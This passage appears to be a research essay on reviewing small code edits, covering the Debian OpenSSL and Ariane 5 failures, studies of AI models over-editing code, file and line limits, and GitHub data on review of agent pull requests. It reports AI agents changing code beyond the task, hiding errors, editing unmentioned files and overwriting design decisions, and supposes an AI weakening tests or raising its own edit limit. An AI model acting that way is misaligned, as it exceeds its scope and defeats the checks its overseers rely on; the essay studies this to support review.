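Programmers had complained about warnings from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors. OpenSSL appeared to be using memory before anything had been stored there. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained Debian's OpenSSL package, traced the warnings to the library's random number generator, where the same line occurred in two different functions. Roeckx turned both lines into comments, which a compiler ignores. Slightly simplified, the edit in each place was:

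```diff
-    MD_Update(&m, buf, j);
+    /* MD_Update(&m, buf, j); */
```

This line mixes the contents of `buf`, an area of memory, into the generator's internal state. In one function, `buf` is where the random output will be written, so mixing in its previous contents hardly matters. In the other, `buf` holds the seed, the unpredictable data that makes the output random, so removing the line kept the seed out of the generator's state.

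Almost nothing still varied except the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program, and by default there were only 32,768 of these. Debian could therefore generate at most about 32,768 different keys for a given type of computer and kind of encryption key, when there should have been far too many to try. An attacker could compute all of them in advance.

Before making the change, Roeckx quoted the two lines on a mailing list for OpenSSL developers, proposed removing them and admitted not knowing how this would affect the generator. A member of the OpenSSL team supported removing them if it helped with debugging. This was not much of a review, because Roeckx had asked about warnings from a debugging tool and had not included the surrounding functions. Roeckx did not submit the finished change to the OpenSSL project for approval, and Debian did not require a second developer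 to approve it.

The altered package entered Debian's development version in September 2006 and its stable release the following April. Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian inherited it. Luciano Bello, another Debian developer, discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008, about 20 months after the first upload. Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal it, because the generator turned even a worthless seed into numbers that looked random.

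The small size of the edit limited what a reviewer had to read, but the harm depended on what the lines did and how many people relied on them. Every key that an affected computer had generated with OpenSSL was suspect. Signing something on an affected computer could also expose a DSA key, a type used for digital signatures, even if the key had been generated on an unaffected computer. Debian could restore the missing line in a single update, but key owners still had to find and replace their keys.

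A limit of 200 lines, or even ten, would have let this edit through. So would a limit on its purpose, since the edit stopped the warnings as intended. A rule about location, such as requiring a cryptographer to approve any change to the random number generator, might have helped. Reading slightly more of the file might have helped too. The function that lost its seeding line exists to add data to the generator's state, and without that line it ignores the data it receives. A reviewer who read the whole function would have had a fair chance of noticing, but a diff normally shows only a few lines on either side of a change.

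People remember this case because it went so badly, so we can't use it to estimate how often small edits do serious damage. Most two-line edits are surely harmless. But the case does show that restricting the number of changed lines doesn't limit how much harm an edit can do. This matters if an AI system might introduce an error in a sensitive place, whether by mistake or deliberately.

### Ariane 5: old code on a new rocket

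Vetted code can fail even when nobody edits it. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its first flight. The fault was in its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system and its software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, where they had worked well, so a diff between the two versions would have shown a reviewer very little.

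The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came close to this limit. The engineers had considered seven such conversions and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected because their values seemed safe and the processor had little spare capacity. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the flight the value became too large, and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had failed a moment earlier for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then processed an error report as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

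The calculation served no purpose at that point. It aligned the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, but Ariane 5 did not need this. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that the unit's requirements had not included Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody had tested the unit against it before the flight.

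The earlier engineers were right about Ariane 4, but they had checked the code together with the speeds it would encounter, and only the code moved to the new rocket. An edit elsewhere can similarly undermine the earlier review of a baseline by sending it larger numbers, more users or a new kind of document. A reviewer relying on the unchanged part of an artifact has to ask what conditions the earlier reviewers assumed and whether the edit alters them. If nobody wrote these conditions down, as with Ariane 5's trajectory, even a careful reviewer may not be able to answer.

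### Tools that show the surroundings

Better displays could give reviewers some of the missing information. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues tested Gherald, a tool that shows the change author's experience and the number of earlier changes and bugs in each file and method. They give the example of a ten-line bug fix that a reviewer approves quickly because it is short, unaware that the file has a history of bugs and that the author has never worked on it. In an experiment with 48 participants, those who had the tool judged the risk of changes better and found more of the known defects, but they were not reliably faster.

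Other tools show how a change affects the structure of a program. Rasoi (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a map of a program's main parts and the connections between them. After an AI agent edits the program, Rasoi draws a new map and marks what the agent added, modified or removed. Users can start with an overview of the whole system and zoom in on individual components.

Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. One asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, and saw from the map that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another asked an agent to divide a program into modules, but the map showed no new parts, and the program turned out to be broken. A third found that the agent had not updated the scripts that load and evaluate a machine-learning model, an omission like the one in the renewals table.

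These anecdotes are encouraging, but Sahni and colleagues relied on interviews, daily reports and a questionnaire, with no comparison group and no planted defects, so we can't tell from the study whether people catch more defects with the map than without it. Ten of the 12 said they felt more confident in their understanding of the program, but they could feel more confident without understanding it better. Some defects also don't show up on a map of parts and connections. For example, the map would probably have shown Debian's random number generator as modified, with every connection still in place.

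Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) did use a comparison group in *Vibe-GUIDE*. Their tool shows a graph of what a program does beside the developer's chat with an AI agent, and highlights the parts the agent changes. An AI model draws the graph and updates it after each edit. They randomly assigned 16 developers to work with or without the tool on three successive extensions of a text-formatting program, then tested how well the developers understood the result.

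The two groups scored about the same on the main part of the test, which covered the features they had just built. The median was 6.0 points out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it. Those who had used the graph tended to know more about how parts of the program were related and less about exactly where the code was, though with eight people in each group this difference may be due to chance. A reviewer needs to know how the parts are related to recognise a delocalised defect. People with the graph also kept a steady pace, while the others slowed down by a median of 4.5 minutes on the later tasks.

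Chou and colleagues did not plant defects either. Every participant's program passed the tests that came with the tasks, so the study gives little evidence of what the graph would have helped them catch. Developers mostly used the graph to explore, and went to the code, the tests and the ordinary diff to check something. All eight who had the graph acknowledged accepting at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them.

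## Do AI systems keep their edits small?

An edit-only rule saves reading only if the edits are small. AI models sometimes rewrite a whole function when changing one line would fix the bug, and the result may still pass every test. Researchers call this over-editing, which means changing more of a working artifact than the task requires. It gives the reviewer more to read and replaces code that somebody had already checked.

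Judging whether an edit is too large requires knowing how large it needed to be, which is rarely clear in ordinary work. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by planting the bugs themselves. They took 400 short, correct Python functions that came with tests and made one or two small changes to each, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or reading the wrong item in a list. They kept a changed function only if it failed its tests. Undoing the changes always repairs the function, so the researchers knew a small repair for every task. Half of these repairs change a single token (such as a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none affects more than two lines.

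### Excess edit distance

The researchers compared the size of each model's edit with the size of the known repair:

excess edit distance = d(model's output, buggy code) − d(minimal repair, buggy code)

Here d is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. An excess of zero means the model's edit was as small as the known repair, and an excess close to one means the model rewrote almost everything.

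Suppose a buggy function has 50 tokens, and the only mistake is a `<` that should be `<=`. The minimal repair replaces one token, so its distance from the buggy code is 1/50, or 0.02. A model makes the same repair but also adds a check:

```python
if not isinstance(days_late, int):
    raise TypeError()
```

The check has 13 tokens, so the output has 63 and is 14 changes away from the buggy code. The distance is 14/63, or about 0.22, and the excess is 0.20. The edit fixes the bug, but the reviewer has to find out whether any part of the program passes something other than a whole number, because that part would now crash.

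The measure agrees well with what programmers prefer. Three developers compared 100 pairs of successful repairs without knowing which model had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess 95% of the time. The developers gave only their impressions, so this doesn't show that reviewers would catch more defects in repairs with less excess. A large excess is sometimes justified. One person examined 100 repairs with a large excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were legitimate alternative fixes and four were unclear.

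### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

In one task, Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models code in which a single number was off by one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Both this edit and the one-line repair passed the same five tests. Among the models that reliably passed the tests, the typical repair inserted between two and 60 lines, depending on the model.

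Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195, about the same as in the example above. The benchmark's functions are typically twice as long as that one, so the average corresponds to roughly 26 unnecessary tokens. The differences between models are large:

| Model, with reasoning | Excess, ordinary request | Excess, told to preserve code | Repairs passing, before and after |
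|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72%, 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82%, 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 76%, 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.08 | 86%, 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91%, 93% |

The third column shows the effect of adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the ordinary request, which ended "Fix and complete my function". The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed rose by 2.3 percentage points, so asking for restraint did not make the models worse at fixing bugs. The word "complete" may have encouraged additions, so people who only ask for a fix might see less over-editing than these figures suggest.

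More capable models don't reliably make smaller edits. In one family of open models, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Reasoning in writing before answering made some models' edits smaller and others' larger.

The additions often change how the code behaves. Among 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, about 64% added checks or fallbacks, and 35% changed what the function returned or did to other data. In one task, the program was supposed to write a record of processor use on each line of a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also made the program collect all the records and write them as a single list. The tests passed, but any other program that reads the file line by line would probably fail. A reviewer checking the bug fix would also have had to notice this unrequested change.

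These functions average only about ten lines, and a tiny repair is always enough. Many real tasks need changes in several places, and nobody knows the minimal edit in advance.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) extends the test to bugs of several lines, some of them in files of more than a thousand lines. It measures precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that were needed to fix the bugs. All the models were told to make minimal edits. GPT-5.5 passed the tests in 84% of tasks with a precision of 61%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 76% with a precision of 78%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both measures, with 85% and 78%, which suggests that a model can fix more bugs without making more unnecessary edits. In a separate test on single-line bugs, letting models try again after seeing the test results raised their pass rate but not their precision.

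### Training a model to leave code alone

Ordinary training may be part of the reason AI systems make large edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the models fixed more bugs but made larger edits.

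The effect was strongest in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Training a seven-billion-parameter model only for correctness raised the share of its repairs that passed from 57% to 68%, but lowered the share that both passed and were no larger than the reference repair from 37% to 8%. The researchers then reduced the reward for correct repairs that were large compared with the model's other correct attempts. With this penalty, 69% of repairs passed, and 68% passed with an edit of minimal size. The penalty applied only once the model was solving a problem often enough, so that it would not learn to avoid mistakes by changing nothing.

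Zhu and colleagues used a simpler reward on a model with four billion parameters:

- a repair that passes earns 0.1 minus its excess edit distance;
- a repair that fails earns −0.2.

A minimal repair therefore earns 0.1, and the one with the extra type check above would earn −0.10. If the excess is above 0.3, a working repair earns less than a broken one. On kinds of bug that had not appeared in training, the trained model repaired 78% of the functions with an average excess of 0.050. When trained with a reward for correctness alone, it repaired 74% with an excess of 0.189. We can't compare 0.050 directly with the 0.131 that frontier models achieved with a prompt, because the model and the problems were different.

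The trained model also made smaller edits when fixing real Java bugs, averaging 35 tokens, down from 52. But it fixed only 7% of these bugs, about as few as before training. Simply showing the model examples of minimal repairs worked less well. It then fixed 93% of the functions with familiar kinds of bugs but only 46% of those with unfamiliar kinds.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had more success with examples in *PAFT*. During training, they gave extra weight to the parts of each solution that matched the buggy code, so the model learned to copy them. On real Java bugs, one small model's success rate rose from 5.8% to 10.1%, and its average edit shrank from 143 characters to 81. Asking the untrained model for "the minimal change" also raised its success rate, to 8.3%, but its average edit was slightly larger than before, at 149 characters. The average edit sizes cover only the bugs each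 version fixed, which may have differed in difficulty. Still, a team shouldn't count on a prompt to keep edits small.

### Larger tasks and newer models

People mostly use AI systems on whole programs, where edits also look bloated at first sight. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 AI repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The median system's successful patches contained 122% more changes than the patches written by the projects' own developers. Instructions to keep the patch minimal made little difference.

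Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found a similar ratio and also examined what the extra lines were for. They studied 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. For each successful patch, they removed one block of changed code at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

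On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Of what the researchers counted as extra, 61% was tests, 21% program code and 13% documentation. On average, 89% of the models' code blocks were needed, compared with 86% of the developers'. The newer models are therefore much better at keeping edits small than one would expect from the 60-line repair.

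The comparison with developers is uncertain because it depends on how one defines needed code. The researchers also ran a stronger check that counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch had. By this measure, the models left more unneeded code than the developers did. But this check probably favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard.

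About 11% of the models' code blocks were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks the researchers could check, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error that it used to report, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as harmless tidying. The models wrote most of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself, and very little was left over from debugging, so having the models clean up their temporary code would hardly help.

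The amount of unneeded code also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of problems, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Claude left 0.34. On a set of longer tasks, about 20% of the models' code blocks were unneeded, close to the developers' 21%. The models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

An AI system may even undo a person's work. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected edits that more than a thousand developers made to AI-suggested code. They showed several models a suggestion and the developer's first correction, and asked them to predict the finished code. The strongest models often changed too much and reversed the developer's correction. If the same happened in ordinary editing, a reviewer would have to check whether an old mistake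 had returned.

### Limits on files and lines

A team doesn't have to rely on a model's restraint. A separate program can check every edit before a person sees it:

```python
ALLOWED = {"fees.py", "test_fees.py"}
MAX_LINES = 50

def within_limits(changes):
    lines = sum(added + removed for _, added, removed in changes)
    return lines <= MAX_LINES and all(path in ALLOWED for path, _, _ in changes)
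```

For each changed file, `changes` gives the name and the number of lines added and removed. The program rejects any edit that touches other files or exceeds 50 lines. The AI system must not be able to alter this program, or it could raise its own limit.

A list of permitted files stops an AI system from changing the password checks, for example, while it edits the library's fines. It doesn't stop an edit to a permitted file from breaking another file, as removing the sort did. Such a list can also cause defects. Student membership required changes to two files, and a list that permitted only the first would have blocked the correct edit and allowed the one that caused a crash.

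A line budget would have stopped GPT-5.4's 65-line repair, but not Debian's two-line edit. It also wouldn't stop an AI system from splitting a large change into smaller edits that each fit the budget. And it would block some tedious but easily checked work, such as renaming a function everywhere it occurs.

The number of changed lines is a rough measure of an edit's size. In Yang and colleagues' human study, three annotators chose between pairs of repairs, and the number of changed characters predicted their choices better than the number of changed lines. A tight limit on changed lines might also lead an AI system to squeeze several steps into one line, which would meet the limit but make the edit harder to review.

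Tests need separate treatment, because if they count towards the budget, the easiest way to meet it is to not write any. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in repaired programs and found that tests written by AI agents caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. It seems sensible to let an AI system add tests freely but not change or delete old ones, because a system that can weaken a test can get a faulty edit past it. This rule still blocks some useful work. When the library introduced its grace period, for example, any old test that expected a fine after one day had to change.

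### Patches instead of whole files

Some AI systems return a complete new copy of the file they are editing, so any line may change by accident. A team can instead require a patch, which typically contains the old lines and their replacements. Ordinary software then applies the patch and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

A patch prevents accidental changes outside the passages it quotes, but it can still quote and replace every line. Luo and colleagues found that the output format did little to reduce the size of edits. A good repair can also be lost if the quoted passage occurs twice or the model misquotes it, because the software can't match the change to a single place in the file.

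The format also affects how well models edit. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), Cheng, Cao and colleagues trained a small model to produce edits in several formats. It completed 57% of the tasks when it rewrote all the code, but only 33% when it wrote an ordinary diff with line numbers, because it often got the numbers wrong. It also completed 57% when it replaced whole functions and identified them by their text. Replacing whole functions seems a reasonable compromise for most teams, although the model could still change something in the function by accident.

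### Tidying up separately

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. A team can require every edit to be either a refactoring or a change in behaviour, never both. The reviewer of a refactoring then mainly has to check that the program still does the same thing, and a computer can help by running the old tests and comparing the outputs of the two versions.

This rule would catch some unrequested changes like those GPT-5.5 made to the processor records, provided somebody tested the file's format. It would miss any difference that the tests and chosen inputs did not reveal. Debian's edit might have passed as a refactoring.

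The rule also slows some work. A programmer may have to reorganise a function before fixing it, and a reviewer may not see why until the fix arrives. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, separating refactoring from other changes did not help reviewers find more defects, so the better argument for the rule is that a computer can check part of the refactoring.

### Rejecting an edit or trimming it

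Automatically rejecting edits that exceed a size limit spares the reviewer from having to argue for a smaller edit, and it prevents a busy person from approving the oversized one anyway. But an automatic check can't distinguish unnecessary lines from those needed for a task that was larger than expected. If the AI system keeps retrying until an edit fits, it may leave out necessary work. After one or two failures, it would be safer to let a person decide whether to raise the limit or divide the task.

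Another option is to trim the edit. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of their own patches and drop what they couldn't justify. This removed about 36% of the unneeded code, and two thirds of what the models dropped was unneeded. They also tried removing every block that the available tests did not require. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and about one patch in nine no longer solved the problem. A trimmed edit is shorter to read, but the trimming may have removed needed code that the reviewer never sees.

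Luo and colleagues had better results with a small model that they trained specifically to shorten patches. Across four repair systems, the average patch had 242% more changes than the developers' before shortening and 4% more afterwards, with no drop in the number of problems solved. Other methods of shortening the same patches reduced that number by between 49 and 217. A team that uses such a tool should rerun the tests on the shortened patch and give the reviewer that version, since it is the one that will join the baseline.

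## How do people review changes written by AI?

Keeping an edit short helps only if somebody reads it. The largest body of evidence on whether people do comes from GitHub, where AI agents have opened many pull requests since early 2025. Most studies use AIDev, a dataset of more than 930,000 of these pull requests, and focus on the 33,596 with detailed records, which come from fairly popular projects. The records are mostly from 2025, so they show how people handled pull requests from agents weaker than today's.

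### Who leaves a review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects. The agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to have a recorded review (71% against 65%). But of those with a review, AI agents alone had reviewed 58% and people alone only 8%. Of the human-written ones with a review, people alone had reviewed 25%. The comparison looks different when it includes the pull requests that nobody reviewed:

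| Share of all pull requests | Written by AI agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Reviewed by both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

A person took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones (the sum of the last two rows). The gap between 8% and 25% is mainly because AI reviewers joined in more often when an agent wrote the change.

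About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with less than 2% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues count most of the remaining comments as human review, but this category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so it is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

The study also misses human reviews that leave no comment. If a maintainer reads and approves a change without commenting, the study counts it as unreviewed, or as reviewed only by AI if an AI reviewer commented. People could therefore have read any of the 70% of agents' pull requests that have no human comment. If they read half of those, the true share with human review would be 65%, not 30%. We also don't know whether silent reading is equally common for both kinds of author, so the near tie between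 30% and 31% may not hold for actual reading.

Review rates also depend on which projects are counted. Across all 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% had no recorded review and a person took part in only 16%. The higher figures come from projects that also appear in the dataset's sample of human-written pull requests, and those projects may have stricter review habits.

### Reviewing what one asked for

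Often the only person who looks at an agent's change is the developer who gave it the task. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced the history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In the average project, the author was the only person in the discussion for 40% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of the human-written ones. Somebody else took part in 25% of the agents' pull requests and 48% of the human-written ones.

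It is debatable whether review becomes less independent when the developer who gave the agent a task also reviews the result. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is a separate reviewer, and independent review has become more common. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is checking their own work. For a bounded edit, the developer is well placed to notice an intent mismatch, where the change does something other than what they asked for. They are less well placed to notice that they asked for the wrong thing, and they may be keen to finish.

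The developer who submits an agent's pull request often makes the final decision on it too. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the submitter had merged 77.5% of the agents' merged pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the human-written ones. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) cites earlier work that describes such merges as mainly self-assessment.

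According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged pull requests by agents were merged within six minutes of being opened, as were 80% of those that received no review or comment. That leaves little time to review code, but a developer may have read the change in their own editor before opening the pull request. Bots also made some of the merges, and the records don't show which ones.

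People seem to be reviewing more of the changes that AI agents write. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. The typical time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. So a team that adopts an edit-only rule today would probably start with more human review than the 2025 data suggest.

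Projects also appear to decide what to review based on the type of change. In projects that sometimes merged changes without review, 69% of the agents' test changes went unreviewed, as did 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. The refactoring figure is a little worrying because refactorings rewrite code that people have already accepted.

### Large changes merge less often

In the jEdit laboratory experiment, reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in large changes. On GitHub, large changes by agents are somewhat less likely to be merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared the 71% of agents' pull requests that projects merged with the rest. In random pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one has more changed lines in nearly 59% of cases and more changed files in about 55%, where 50% would mean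 no difference. One maintainer who turned down a change wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

Averages over several agents can mislead, however. OpenAI's Codex opened about two thirds of the pull requests, and projects merged 83% of them, compared with 43% of those by GitHub's Copilot. If the two agents also differ in the size of their changes, size may only indicate which agent wrote the change. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), which covers 71,677 pull requests, removing Codex reversed a gap associated with co-authorship, from −21.8 to +23.7 percentage points.

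Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that larger changes merged less often, even after controlling for differences between agents and for whether anyone had reviewed the change. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a dose-response study by Destefanis and colleagues as finding that larger pull requests meet more friction and merge less often. The link between size and merging is therefore fairly consistent, but none of this evidence shows that size itself is the cause. Large changes tend to come from difficult tasks, and they have more time to conflict with other people's work while they wait.

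### Why merging doesn't measure defects caught

A low merge rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are catching bad changes. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 edits, 20 of which contain a defect, and both merge 70 and reject 30. The first reviewer's rejections include 15 of the faulty edits, so five faulty edits join the baseline. The second rejects edits because they are long or duplicate other work. These happen to include six faulty edits, so the other 14 join the baseline.

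Real rejections often resemble the second reviewer's. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 unmerged pull requests by agents and looked for the main reason in each case:

- 228 (38%) had no meaningful human involvement at all;
- 142 duplicated another pull request;
- 99 failed automatic builds or tests;
- 19 were technically wrong;
- 15 were incomplete.

The other cases were mostly unwanted features, trial submissions and misunderstandings. So very few rejections happened because a reviewer had read the change and found a mistake.

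A reviewer who finds a defect in an AI agent's change often asks for a correction and then merges the change. Nachuma and Zibran read the discussions of 60 pull requests. In 32 of them, a reviewer gave specific feedback and the agent revised the code, and 30 of those were merged. In their larger analysis, receiving a review was the strongest predictor of merging. Reviewers may have improved these changes, or they may have chosen to review changes that already looked promising.

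A better measure would track what happens to the code after it is merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) did this for 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human-written ones or less often, and most of the differences could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but the agents worked mainly on repetitive and well-defined tasks. The data also end in November 2025, so people had little time to notice the subtler bugs in recent changes.

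### What an AI label does to a reader's eyes

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before 2022, but some passages were labelled as generated by "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool. The same passage was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others, so any difference in how they read it had to come from the label.

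Participants looked longer at labelled code, except in very short passages, where the label made practically no difference. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that otherwise took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) to a 25-line passage.

The researchers also measured how far the eye jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change jump length, and Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the code without reviewing it more thoroughly. I would be cautious about that conclusion, since someone who reads a passage twice with the same eye movements may well understand it better.

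The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Some moved back and forth between prompt and code to check that they matched. Part of the extra time may therefore come from checking the code against the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. For bounded edits, showing the original request beside the diff could help a reviewer notice when the edit doesn't match what was intended.

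Twenty participants said they reviewed all the code in the same way. The other 12 changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right and said they paid little attention to labelled code, but spent more time on it.

The experiment does not show whether the extra time helps. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but did not measure how many of them participants found. Each file, about 77 lines long, was also entirely new, so participants had no old version to compare it with and no earlier approval to rely on. The results therefore can't show how people read an AI system's edit to a file they already trust.

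### Expecting nothing to be wrong

Someone who reviews an edit to a vetted file has good reason to expect few problems, because the file has worked for years, most earlier edits were fine, and this one is short. That expectation could make the reviewer miss the rare edit that is wrong.

Psychologists know this effect from visual search, the task airport screeners do when they look for weapons in X-ray images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. But Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses came from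 answering too quickly.

Unlike an airport screener, a code reviewer has minutes instead of seconds, can return to a change before approving it, and has to work out what the code does instead of recognising a shape. Ordinary faults are also common enough, as at Cisco, to give reviewers regular practice in finding them. Airport screening is a better comparison for very rare and serious faults, such as a deliberately harmful edit or one like Debian's, because a reviewer who often corrects variable names may never have seen such an edit.

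Research on automation supports this. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Diomidis Spinellis describes automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check less for oneself. When a machine makes a recommendation, people are more likely to accept a wrong one and less likely to notice a problem the machine missed, such as the forgotten renewals table in the library example. Spinellis adds that AI-written code tends to look plausible even when it is faulty, and that it can pass the tests without the reviewer understanding it.

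There is some evidence that reviewers on GitHub become more lenient toward changes written by AI. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

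Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers write less when they have no objection, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before. The agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured the quality of their code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The finding is also compatible with the rise in review coverage that Agarwal and colleagues observed, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes lighter.

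Two laboratory results are evidence against a simple link between trust and carelessness. The AI label made people look longer. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six patches to a charting program, each attributed to either a senior developer who earned $100 an hour or a junior one who earned $40. The attribution changed where the students looked but had no significant effect on how well they reviewed the patches, though with so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

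Both experiments were too short for habits to form, and participants knew that researchers were recording their eyes. Some participants in the labelling experiment admitted that in their jobs they review the work of familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly. More importantly, both experiments varied what participants believed about the author but not what they believed about the surrounding code, which is what matters for a vetted baseline. Trust in a baseline probably reduces attention to the unchanged lines, because the rule is meant to save that attention. It is still unknown whether it also reduces attention to the changed lines.

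A team could measure this for itself by occasionally planting a known error in an edit, recording whether the reviewer finds it, and removing it before the merge. This would also make errors less rare, which might help keep reviewers alert.

### More code, the same number of readers

Even an attentive reviewer has limited time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that still depends on people, including review. Their data fit this explanation, but releases may lag for other reasons, such as a lack of demand for new versions.

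The first two figures imply that developers wrote about five times as many lines for each pull request (8.41 divided by 1.65). This estimate is rough because not all code goes through a pull request, but it suggests that without a limit, AI tools push teams away from small edits.

Salesforce, a business software company, saw something similar. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, its engineers Appajodu and Boyapati report that code volume grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Changes waited longer for review, yet the time people spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or even fell. At Smart Bear's recommended pace, 1,000 lines would take at least two hours. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer engaging properly with the largest changes. However, they published no defect counts, and they had a reason to stress the problem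 because they were introducing the company's own review tool.

A developer working alone can have the same problem. In CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), the maintainer of a dashboard for managing computer clusters describes running two agents at once. They produced code faster than anyone could read it. Within weeks, builds were failing for obscure reasons, and the agents had edited files the maintainer hadn't mentioned and overwritten design decisions from the day before. A list of permitted files would have prevented some of this.

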